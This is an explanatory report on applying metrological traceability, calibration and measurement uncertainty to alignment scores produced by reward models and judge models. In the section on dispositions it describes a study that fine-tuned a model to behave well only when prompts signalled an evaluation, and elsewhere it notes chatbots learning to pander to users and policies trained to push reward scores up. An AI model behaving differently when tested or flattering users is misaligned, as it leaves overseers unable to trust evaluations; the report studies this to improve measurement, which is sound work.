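# Metrological traceability for alignment scores produced by reward models

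## Reward models, alignment scores and the vocabulary of measurement

An alignment score is a number that a developer offers as evidence that a language model behaves as intended. Usually another model produces it, such as a reward model trained on people's preferences to rate responses, or a judge model, which is an ordinary language model prompted to grade them. Developers use the scores to guide training and also report them in papers and release notes as evidence that the training worked.

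Traceability is the standard that metrology, the science of measurement, sets for numbers that strangers need to rely on. A result is traceable when a documented chain of calibrations relates it to a stated reference, with an uncertainty at each link. To judge whether an alignment score could meet this standard, readers need to know how the scores are produced and what metrologists mean by their terms.

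### How people's choices become a reward model

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the technique into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model, now called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now only one part of the late stage of training. For mathematics and other domains with checkable answers, developers reward the policy for answers verified as correct. Reward models matter most where no such check exists, as with tone or helpfulness.

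The raw material is a choice. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and nobody has to put a number on anything. The numbers come from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, whose classic use is ranking sports teams. It assigns each competitor a hidden strength, and the probability that a beats b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes:

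P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose response a has a score of 3.2 and response b a score of 2.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer a to b 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 103.2 and 102.2 would also give 73%.

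To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. They run both responses of each pair through it and compute a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point lower. Minimizing the average loss over many thousands of pairs pushes the scores of chosen responses up relative to those of rejected ones.

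*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions that the formula makes about annotators. On this account, every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value through a personal bias and always answers accordingly, so all the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. The difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses must also follow a logistic distribution; a normal distribution gives Thurstone's older model instead. An annotator who would answer the same question differently at another time violates the assumption of consistent answers, but the same formula also follows if the randomness is in each comparison and the annotators' values are fixed.

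A second difficulty is that reward-model training data are sparse. Public arenas also use Bradley-Terry to rank whole chatbots, based on people's votes between anonymous answers. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating 130 strengths. In reward-model training, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate each response's strength separately, so the reward model learns to predict scores from features of the text. A reward score is therefore a prediction, and during RLHF it is nearly always a prediction about a response that no annotator has seen.

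In the last step, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score if the policy drifts too far from a frozen copy made before this step.

### Judge models

Developers can use a judge model without preference data. They write instructions, add the user's question and the responses, and have an existing language model evaluate them. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an influential chat evaluation. Its instructions are to compare two answers impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, without favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. The output is a short explanation followed by the letter A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. With other prompts, the judge grades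 a single response. Developers often set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero so that the ratings vary less.

A standard reward model maps one response to one number on an open-ended scale, while a judge model typically returns a category with some reasoning. The distinction isn't sharp, because some developers train language models specifically to be judges, and many use judges to create the preference data they then train on. Lambert notes that judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks made for reward models.

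### Four numbers under one name

A developer might test a new policy on 200 prompts and calculate three scores. If the reward model's scores for the 200 responses average 1.8, that is the mean reward, the same kind of average that RLHF optimises. If a judge compares each response with one from an older model and picks the new one 130 times, the win rate is 65%. If a judge checks each response against a criterion, such as avoiding dangerous instructions, and 180 pass, the pass rate is 90%.

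The win rate, pass rate and mean reward all describe the policy, but each also depends on something else. The win rate would change with a different baseline, and the pass rate with a stricter criterion. The mean reward depends on the reward model's own scale, so a reader can't interpret a mean of 1.8 without having seen other scores from that model.

The developer might also report that the reward model has an accuracy of 90%. This figure describes the reward model, and the policy it scores could still be terrible. Accuracy is measured on a benchmark of preference pairs, each of which holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The best-known benchmark is RewardBench. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), it has about 3,000 pairs from 23 datasets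 in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and the overall score is the average of the four accuracies.

According to *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), RewardBench's labels for which response is better are based on the judgement of people or of a strong model such as GPT-4. Where a model supplied the label, high accuracy means that the reward model agrees with another instrument, which somebody still has to check.

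A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model will work well in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark's successor, found that accuracy was a strong signal of how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, where a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. High accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF, because those results also depended on details of the training setup that a general benchmark cannot capture.

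### One job, two literatures

Since long before RLHF, researchers in translation and summarisation have spent decades building evaluation metrics, programs that rate the quality of machine-written text, and testing them against human ratings. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models do the same job, since both take in generated text and return a score that is meant to agree with human judgement. The main difference is that metrics are used to monitor models, while reward models are used to train them.

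Papers in the two fields cite each other less than one would expect. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted their citations by keywords in the titles and abstracts of the cited works. Less than 10% of all citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work in their own field. Keyword sorting is crude, but the pattern was stable across years, and a count by publication venue also showed that reward-model papers mainly cite work from machine-learning venues.

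Because of this separation, researchers can overlook relevant metrics. A multilingual version of RewardBench includes a hard set of translation pairs, and its creators concluded that reward models needed more sophisticated mechanisms to handle it, but they hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On English-to-Chinese pairs it picked the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, and on English-to-German pairs it was within a point of the best large model. It did much worse on translations into English, at 59% against 71% and 77%. CometKiwi was therefore not a general replacement for the larger models, but it should have been included in the comparison.

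Two instruments can agree closely because they share an error, which is a problem for using language models as measuring instruments. Gehrmann asked several language models to judge whether summaries were attributable to their source articles, using 7,793 examples with human labels. The correlation between the models' verdicts and the human labels ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, while a metric trained for the task reached 0.59. Yet two of the strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human raters. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but they could still agree because they share an error.

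Gehrmann does not want research on reward models and evaluation metrics to merge. A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), so a model used to train a policy would be a poor choice for grading it. Many reward models also encode one organisation's own rules on, for example, what a model should refuse, and Gehrmann infers that such models are not comparable with one another. This is an obstacle to a common standard of measurement, though a smaller one for evaluation metrics, whose targets are narrower and more clearly defined.

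### The vocabulary of measurement

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) gives the standard definitions in its *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. The example of a kitchen scale makes them easier to follow.

A cook wants to know how much flour is in a bag. The measurand is the quantity one intends to measure, here the mass of the flour without the bag, so the cook tips the flour onto the pan of a scale. The display shows 758 g, which is an indication, the raw value an instrument provides. The cook does not yet know how good that value is.

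To find out, the cook borrows a 500 g weight that its maker guarantees to within 1 g. This weight is the reference. A reference can also be a measurement procedure or the practical realisation of a unit's definition (JCGM, 2012). With the weight on the pan, the display shows 508 g, and a few repeats give readings from 507 to 509 g.

JCGM defines calibration in two steps. The first relates the instrument's indications to the values of known standards, with the uncertainties on both sides. The second uses that relation to turn later indications into results. People often stop after the first step, but the second is less simple than it looks. Suppose a scale reads 508 g for a 500 g standard weight and 758 g for some flour. If the scale reads 8 g too high everywhere, the flour weighs 750 g. If it reads 1.6% too high everywhere, the flour weighs 746 g. The 500 g weight alone can't show which error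 the scale has, but adding a 1 kg weight probably would.

Until the cook finds one, the result is something like 748 g, give or take 4 g. The 4 g is the measurement uncertainty, which describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. It includes doubt about the reference weight and the correction, as well as the scatter of the readings. A measurement result normally needs both a value and its uncertainty.

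The cook could also turn a screw until the display showed 500 g. JCGM calls this adjustment, warns against confusing it with calibration, and notes that an instrument usually needs calibrating again afterwards. The distinction applies quite well to reward models. Training changes the model until its scores fit a set of labels, which is much closer to adjustment than to calibration. After training, the mean reward of 1.8 is still an average of indications, and somebody would still have to establish what it corresponds to.

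Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" in a different sense, which this report calls probability calibration. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. To test a Bradley-Terry reward model, researchers can collect pairs of responses whose scores differ by 1 and check whether people prefer the higher-scoring response in 73% of them, the rate the model predicts. If people prefer it in only 60%, the model fails the test but may still be useful as a measuring instrument. Once someone has established, with stated uncertainties, that a gap of 1 corresponds to 60%, others can correct for the difference, as a cook corrects for a scale that reads high.

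Gehrmann points out that *RewardBench 2* and similar benchmarks report accuracy but not the calibration of the scores. Multiplying every score from a reward model by ten does not change its accuracy, because the higher score in each pair is still the higher one, but it raises a predicted preference of 73% to 99.995%.

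## What metrological traceability requires

Checking a reward model's scores against people's choices and publishing the relation, with uncertainties, would count as one calibration of the model, but traceability requires much more. The definition states its requirements in one sentence, and several common mistakes come from reading only part of it.

### The definition and its notes

Entry 2.41 of the JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines metrological traceability as a "property of a measurement result". The term therefore applies to a reported value with its uncertainty, such as 748 g of flour give or take 4 g, and not to the kitchen scale that produced it.

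Someone must be able to relate that result "to a reference", such as the cook's 500 g weight. JCGM adds that whoever specifies the reference must also say when they used it to set up the chain, and the kilogram shows why this matters.

Before 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal prototype. Laboratories now realise the unit by experiment, and because the experiments disagree slightly, national institutes work from an agreed value. *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), from the international committee for mass (CCM), gives the latest value, which took effect on 1 March 2026. It puts the old prototype at 12 micrograms below a kilogram, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. CCM recommends that institutes state on their certificates which value they used. The average of the last three comparisons was about 15 micrograms below, but the 2023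 value was 7 micrograms below, and CCM limits each change to 5 micrograms to keep the scale stable. Even for mass, then, the reference that laboratories pass on depends partly on an agreed limit as well as on measurement.

A "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects the result to the reference. Each calibration after the first uses a standard whose value comes from the previous calibration, and JCGM calls this sequence a calibration hierarchy. "Documented" means that an outsider can follow the steps, and "unbroken" means that none is missing. The preprint *Metrological Traceability* (2025) treats traceability as all or nothing. On that view, if the chain between a win rate and its human labels includes an unexamined judge model, the win rate is not traceable, however good the labels are.

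Most measurements depend on several inputs. Calibrating a weighing scale, for example, can involve air pressure, temperature and humidity as well as mass. JCGM says that the value of each input should itself be traceable, with effort in proportion to its effect on the result, so the traceability chain may branch or form a network. *Metrological Traceability*, a technical note by Possolo, Bruce and Watters from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US metrology institute, counts an input as significant if changing its value or uncertainty would change the digits that one ought to report. A win rate also has inputs, including the prompts, the baseline model and the judge's instructions. If rewording the instructions moves the win rate from 65% to 61%, the wording is a significant input.

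The definition describes the calibrations as "each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". Each calibration adds its own uncertainty to what carries over from the ones before it. In its notes, JCGM warns that traceability does not ensure that the final uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that nobody has made a mistake.

According to JCGM, a comparison between two measurement standards may count as a calibration, but only if people use it to check, and if necessary correct, the value and uncertainty of one of them. If two judge models agree 89% of the time, that doesn't calibrate either one, because neither has an established value to check against. JCGM also prefers the full term "metrological traceability", because "traceability" alone often refers to the history of a sample or document. A developer that logs every dataset and model version behind a score has usefully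 documented the score's history, but hasn't related the score to a reference.

All this comes from the third edition, which JCGM published in 2008 and corrected in 2012. A fourth edition is close. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a decision in January to put the final draft to a vote, with only editorial changes still possible. Voting on the parallel draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, ran from April to July 2026. JCGM does not appear to have published the new edition yet, so the third is still the one to cite. In the draft, metrological traceability becomes entry 5.22. JCGM considered redefining measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about the measurand's value after measuring, which is nearly NIST's definition. It kept the old wording after its two working groups failed to agree.

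### From tin metal to canned tomatoes

Possolo and colleagues give the example of a tin solution that NIST sells in 50 mL bottles for calibrating laboratory instruments. Its certificate and those of a company that uses it give the numbers for two links in a real traceability chain.

The chain starts with weighing. NIST assayed high-purity tin metal and prepared the solution by mass, so it could calculate the concentration from the weighed amounts. It then measured the concentration with a spectrometer that identifies elements by the light they emit, calibrated with three tin standards that NIST had prepared independently. The certificate, NIST's *Standard Reference Material 3161a*, gives the weighted mean of the two values as 10.011 mg of tin per gram of solution, plus or minus 0.025 mg (0.25%) at 95% confidence. The uncertainty covers the preparation, the spectrometer, any disagreement between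 the two methods and possible changes in the solution over time. The value is traceable to the unit of mass in the International System of Units (SI).

The next link comes from Inorganic Ventures, a company that makes reference solutions. In July 2023 it certified a much weaker tin solution that it had measured against this NIST lot. The certified value was 10.008 ± 0.075 micrograms per millilitre, an uncertainty of 0.75%. This relative uncertainty is three times NIST's because it includes NIST's uncertainty as well as the company's own from measuring, weighing and diluting. The company's balances, thermometers and glassware also need calibrating, which adds side branches to the chain.

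Suppose a food laboratory buys the company's solution, calibrates its spectrometer with it and measures the tin in a can of tomatoes. If preparing the sample and reading the instrument add an uncertainty of 2%, the total uncertainty is about 2.1%, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Nearly all of that comes from the laboratory's own work, so it would gain more from improving its sample preparation than from a perfect reference solution, which would only reduce the total to 2%.

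A traceability claim also depends on dates. NIST certified its lot only until 30 September 2023, and Possolo and colleagues say that nobody should use an expired material to establish a traceability claim. Inorganic Ventures' certificate dates from July 2023, so its comparison fell within the limit. By May 2026 the company was certifying another tin solution against a newer NIST lot. Describing both products only as traceable to "NIST tin" would hide the fact that they trace to different lots.

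A bottled solution can also change before it expires. Once a user takes NIST's solution out of its sealed bag, water escapes through the plastic and the solution loses about 0.2% of its mass a year. A year outside the bag would therefore use up most of the 0.25% margin, and the certificate makes the user responsible for allowing for this loss. Because of such changes, the 2025 preprint compares traceability to a relay race rather than a chain. Each runner carries the baton for a while, and it may not arrive in the condition in which it started. A frozen reward model stays the same, but a judge model accessed over the internet can change whenever its provider updates it.

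### What a valid claim contains

According to Possolo and colleagues, valid claims of traceability have six elements in common, and every link in the chain needs them:

1. a clearly defined property, quantitative or qualitative, that someone has measured;
2. a complete description of the measuring system or working standard;
3. a stated result, with both a value and a documented evaluation of its uncertainty;
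4. a complete specification of the reference at the time of the comparison;
5. a programme of checks showing the state of the measuring system at all times that matter to the claim;
6. a programme of checks showing the state of the reference when the comparison took place.

A calibration certificate describes an instrument on the day it was calibrated, so programmes of checks are needed to provide evidence that it was still behaving the same way on the day it was used. The checks may be simple. The cook could weigh the same brick every morning and write down the reading. Under NIST's checklist, a customer who sends an instrument away for calibration first records how it behaves on site, then repeats the same measurements when it comes back. The customer compares the two sets using the instrument's original values, not the newly calibrated ones, so that any change in the instrument will show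 up. The customer also checks the instrument just before and just after the measurement that has to be traceable.

Only measurement results can be traceable. Possolo and colleagues reject the common practice of calling an instrument or a laboratory traceable. The phrase "traceable to NIST" makes sense only as shorthand for a result's relation to standards that NIST maintains. Buying NIST's tin solution or having an instrument calibrated at NIST does not make a laboratory's measurements traceable. Similarly, calibrating a reward model against human labels would not make the model traceable. Each later score would still need its own uncertainty and evidence that the calibration applied to the responses being scored.

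According to the preprint, some of this confusion comes from the wording of the definition, which mentions calibrations but never says that the final measurement must meet the same requirements. Readers therefore conclude that a calibrated instrument is enough. ISO 9001, a quality-management standard with more than 800,000 certified organisations, reinforces this misreading because its traceability clause covers only the measuring equipment. The criticism seems fair, although the definition's opening words refer to a measurement result, which rules out the mistake if read literally.

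Whoever provides a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and whoever uses the result must assess that claim, sometimes with help from specialist assessment bodies. NIST vouches only for results that it provides itself or through its official programmes, because most of the steps behind anyone else's claim take place at sites it does not control. For alignment scores, this means that the developer must document the traceability claim, and that a reader given only a win rate cannot assess it.

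A traceable result can still be too uncertain to be useful. Suppose the legal limit for tin in canned food is 200 mg/kg and a laboratory reports 197 ± 4 mg/kg for a can of tomatoes. Even if the traceability chain is flawless, the result does not settle whether the tomatoes are legal. An uncertainty of 40 mg/kg would make the result less informative but no less traceable. Traceability sets no upper limit on uncertainty, so users have to decide how much they can tolerate. A developer choosing between two versions of a policy whose pass rates differ by one point needs a far smaller uncertainty than one checking that a policy does not fail badly.

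### Counts, categories and ranks

A note in the vocabulary repeats a list of elements that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation drew up in 2002, including traceability to the SI and accredited technical competence. An alignment score could not meet that standard, since no SI unit measures helpfulness or harmlessness. According to the preprint, however, the organisation dropped the list from the latest revision of its document, and NIST's six elements do not mention the SI. Possolo and colleagues also explain how results can be traceable to other references.

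Possolo and colleagues first consider counting, using the example of a technician who looks at 100 white blood cells from a patient and finds 63 neutrophils, a common type of white cell. They argue that a count needs two standards. One is the sequence of whole numbers, which causes no trouble. The other defines what is to be counted, and it lies outside the SI. They consider the conventional position, that a count is traceable to the number one, as unproductive as pointing out that 63 × 1 = 63.

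They compare this standard to a holotype, the specimen to which zoologists tie the name of a species. One specimen is sometimes too few, because mallard drakes and hens, for example, look quite different. Neutrophils vary too, so the standard might have to be a varied collection of images, with descriptions of features such as a nucleus with several lobes. The count also needs an uncertainty. Using a Poisson model, in which the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, the technician might report 63 neutrophils give or take 8. With the total fixed at 100 cells, a binomial model would give about 5, so the report should also state which model was used. This uncertainty covers the variation between blood smears from the same person and possibly slips in counting, but not errors by a technician who has the wrong idea of what a neutrophil looks like.

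A pass rate is a count of the same sort. If a judge model passes 180 of 200 responses for avoiding dangerous instructions, the counting is again easy, but deciding what qualifies as a pass is difficult. A response might refuse and then name the two chemicals involved, or it might give instructions that wouldn't work. Two developers who classify such responses differently could both report 90% despite having counted different things. A written criterion helps, but the neutrophil example suggests that developers would also need a varied collection of responses already judged as pass or fail, including difficult cases.

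Each verdict in that count is a value of a nominal property, one whose values are names. Such values have no order and can only be the same or different. Possolo and colleagues use the example of the base at a given position in a strand of DNA, which is adenine, cytosine, guanine or thymine. Identifying the base can be traceable if it involves comparison with an accepted standard for that base, such as a reference mass spectrum. The uncertainty is expressed as probabilities, say 93% for adenine, 4% for guanine, 2% for cytosine and 1% for thymine. The uncertainty of a judge model's verdict could be expressed in the same way, with 85% for "pass" and 15% for "fail", provided that someone had established how reliable those percentages were.

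Uncertainty about a category can be expressed in words instead of numbers. When NIST prepared a reference material from the ginkgo tree, it identified the species by sequencing the plant's DNA and graded its confidence on a four-level scale from "Ambiguous" to "Most Confident". NIST certifies an identity only at the top level.

Metrologists disagree about whether assigning things to categories counts as measurement. Possolo and colleagues call it measurement, at least in some cases. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls it "examination" and covers it in a separate chapter, with entries for examination uncertainty, examination calibration and examination traceability. The choice of term matters little for alignment scores, because the draft includes categories and defines parallel concepts for them. At a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025, JCGM's working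 group on uncertainty concluded that metrology and AI need a shared terminology and that uncertainty matters when AI systems classify things.

Ordinal properties have an order but no meaningful differences or ratios. The standard example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Its reference is a set of ten minerals, and a geologist places a specimen by testing which of them it scratches and which scratch it. A specimen that scratches fluorite (4) and is scratched by apatite (5) lies between the two. That result can be traceable to the Mohs scale even though the scale has no unit. But the step from 4 to 5 need not be the same size as the step from 9 to 10, so the geologist can't meaningfully subtract Mohs values, and an average Mohs hardness means very little.

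The scratch test resembles an annotator's choice between two responses, since both rank things by comparing them in pairs. Unlike the annotator's choice, its result does not depend on personal taste, because quartz scratches fluorite whoever is holding it. The Mohs scale still shows that traceability is not limited to quantities like mass and length. Traceability requires a reference that "the relevant community", in the words of Possolo and colleagues, recognises and accepts, and for hardness a set of ten minerals is enough.

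### Seven conditions for an alignment score

The definition and NIST's six elements come down to seven conditions that an alignment score would have to meet:

- Someone has defined the quantity, closely enough that two developers who set out to measure it would be measuring the same thing.
- The score has a scale, so that readers know whether they may subtract two scores or average them, or only put them in order.
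- There is a reference with a stated value and uncertainty, which the people who rely on the score accept. The developer gives its version and the date of use.
- Calibrations link the score to that reference without a gap, including any step in which one model supplies the labels for another.
- The result is repeatable, and the developer knows how far it moves when the prompts, annotators, judge or laboratory change.
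- The score comes with an uncertainty that takes in every link of the chain as well as the scatter of the last measurement.
- Checking continues after calibration. A kitchen scale can drift, but flour does not learn how to weigh more, whereas RLHF trains a policy to get higher scores from the reward model.

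## Defining the quantity that an alignment score measures

A developer cannot meet any of the seven conditions without first defining what the score should measure, and "alignment" is too vague a definition. Researchers define the word in many ways, some of them incompatible, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials. Nobody knows what coherent goals or values today's models have, if any, so most research defines alignment more narrowly as ensuring that AI "behaves as intended". This definition still doesn't specify whose intentions count, or in which situations.

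Under entry 2.3 of the JCGM's vocabulary, specifying a measurand, the quantity to be measured, requires knowing the kind of quantity and describing the state of whatever carries it. A steel rod is slightly longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so a machinist who wants its length at 20 °C has to correct a measurement made in a warmer room. For an alignment score, the equivalent of the rod at 20 °C is a particular version of a policy, with particular settings, answering particular prompts.

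Developers also have to say whether the score describes the model or the product built around it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two clinical assistants that run on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies first, so their answers about a drug interaction will differ. Length measurements can be corrected for temperature because the rate at which steel expands is known, but there may be no such constant for correcting alignment scores between products. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions for helping users check the models' answers, one model's rating rose to the maximum and another's did not change.

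### Four candidates

The quantity closest to what a reward model learns is the share of a named group of people who would prefer one response to another under given instructions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends reading benchmark scores as alignment to a specified population under specified conditions, not to timeless "human values". A full statement might be that 64% of adult English speakers in Kenya, asked in March 2026 which answer was more helpful, preferred the new policy's responses to the old one's on a published set of prompts. This is specific enough that two survey firms could try to measure the same quantity. Disagreement between raters is not a problem, because the share describes it.

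People can prefer the wrong things. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that a chatbot trained to say what users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. Its preference share would then rise, and the measurement of that share could still be accurate.

A developer could instead measure compliance with a written specification, such as the share of responses that satisfy every clause in version 2.1 of its rules. Outsiders can read such a document and cite its version. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on using AI for measurement in social science, recommends committing to an explicit rubric that also covers edge cases. In its example, three researchers would all publish their results as "economic policy uncertainty", although one counts newspaper articles that contain certain words, another asks a language model whether each article conveys such uncertainty, and a third considers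 only federal policy.

Most safety benchmarks lack an anchor of this kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that only 79 (38%) grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Writing the rules is also hard, because some laboratory protocols serve both harmless and dangerous biology, and a harmful task can sometimes be split into steps that are each harmless. Even perfect compliance would show only that the developer built the system to specification, which engineers call verification. Developers would still need validation, which checks whether the specification describes the right system, because a policy can comply fully with bad rules.

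The easiest quantity to define is the rate of a named harmful behaviour on a defined set of situations, such as how often a policy gives working instructions for an explosive across 500 listed prompts. To measure it, researchers still have to check what the policy did. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) criticises a habit of labelling the behaviour by the condition meant to induce it. For example, if a prompt pushes a model to flatter the user, the response is labelled flattery regardless of what the model wrote.

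*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the researchers read roughly 25 examples and 25 responses before admitting a benchmark for a named failure. They checked that the labels were right and that the responses showed the target behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the setup. This check is sensible, but the sample is small. If 1 response in 20 came from a misunderstanding, a sample of 25 would contain no such responses about 28% of the time.

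Choosing the situations also means choosing how to weight them. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 80.6% of those involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real chats, these categories made up 0.14% and 0.79% of queries. That gives about 7 and 153 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, so a fourfold difference in failure rates becomes a 22-fold difference in unrefused requests. (Their table has 1,150 for the second figure, which does not follow from its inputs.) The rate on the test set and the rate in use are different measurands, so anyone reporting a rate has to specify which one it is.

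Most readers probably want an alignment score to measure a disposition, meaning the policy's tendency to behave as intended in situations nobody has tried. Solubility is a disposition, since a sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. A chemist can dissolve one lump and trust the result for the others, because sugar behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, so its test results may not hold in other situations.

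Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the difficulty formally. Let θ be a complete account of how a policy would behave in every situation, and let E be a test with a finite set of possible conversations. Two accounts θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under E if they give the same probability to everything the tester could observe:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that E could produce

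If policies can detect signs that they are being tested, this equation can hold both for a policy that always behaves well and for one that does so only in tests, and no method of scoring the responses will distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by fine-tuning a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly.

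That model was designed to behave this way, so the demonstration shows that such policies can exist but not how common they are. It still matters for measurement, because nobody has a way to correct for a policy that recognises tests. JCGM allows for instruments that disturb what they measure, but its example has a known correction. Connecting a voltmeter can lower a battery's voltage, and an engineer corrects for the drop using the internal resistances of the battery and voltmeter. Santos-Grueiro concludes that behavioural tests can bound behaviour under the conditions tested, and that going further would take evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as signals from inside the model.

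A developer who draws prompts at random from a defined population of real requests can use ordinary statistics to make a more modest extension, from the sampled prompts to the rest of that population. NIST separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in roughly this way. The extension fails if the policy behaves differently on test prompts than on the others.

### Two laboratories, both at 80%

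Suppose two laboratories each test their own policy on the same 1,000 prompts, and both report that 80% of the responses are harmless. Laboratory A told its raters to mark a response as harmful only if it would help someone cause physical injury. Laboratory B told its raters to mark any response that could injure, insult or mislead someone.

The laboratories then exchange responses and rate them again. A's policy drops to 62% under B's stricter instructions, and B's policy rises to 94% under A's. B's policy is therefore ahead by 14 or 18 points, depending on the definition, even though the headline scores matched.

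To someone who knows only that A's policy is "80% harmless", "harmless" could mean either thing, so 62% and 80% are both correct values of the quantity. Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty. JCGM defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the finite amount of detail in the definition of the measurand. It is the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice when measuring that quantity. The cook's flour has some too, because flour takes up water in damp weather. Unless the recipe specifies how dry the flour should be, "the mass of the flour" can vary by several grams, and a better scale won't reduce that uncertainty.

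Collecting more data doesn't close the gap between 62% and 80% either. With 1,000 responses, random selection of prompts gives A's 80% a margin of about 2.5 points either way at 95% confidence. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to 0.8 points, but the gap would stay the same. If every value in the gap is equally plausible, the usual conversion divides half its width by the square root of 3, which gives a standard uncertainty of 5.2 points, compared with about 1.3 points from sampling 1,000 responses. The 5.2 figure may be too low, since a third laboratory could write different instructions and get a score outside this range.

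Each laboratory can remedy this with almost no effort by publishing its instructions as part of the definition. Some doubt will remain about how to read them, such as whether a list of poisonous garden plants helps someone cause physical injury. If careful readings of A's instructions give its policy scores anywhere from 79% to 81%, the definitional uncertainty has shrunk from 5.2 points to about 0.6. JCGM notes that any change in the descriptive detail leads to another definitional uncertainty, so a laboratory that rewrites its instructions has to estimate it again.

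Physical metrology has the same problem. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), on measurement in chip manufacturing, gives the example of the width of a line on a chip, which could mean the width at the top, the width at the bottom or some average. Different instruments respond to different ones. When national metrology institutes compare results, they try to agree on a definition first and then correct each measurement towards it. The two laboratories have exchanged responses, so they know how each policy scores under both sets of instructions and can now choose one set as the definition.

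### Does validity have to come first?

An opponent could accept all of this and still reject the project. The argument has four steps:

1. Metrology presupposes a well-defined quantity.
2. Alignment is a contested construct, an abstract property that people define in different ways and cannot observe directly.
3. Researchers must therefore show that a score measures alignment before anyone traces it to a reference. Psychologists call this property construct validity.
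4. Until they have done so, a claim of traceability will make a doubtful score look trustworthy.

The opening premise is a little too strong. According to JCGM's *2.1 measurement*, measurement presupposes a description of the quantity "commensurate with the intended use" of the result. A definition, like an uncertainty, can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

There is good evidence that the meaning of alignment is contested. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example from the alignment benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests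 to compare results. Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the decimal places in these percentages mean little.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning did, but the correlations between benchmarks for refusal, bias and safety detection were often weak, and many were close to zero or negative.

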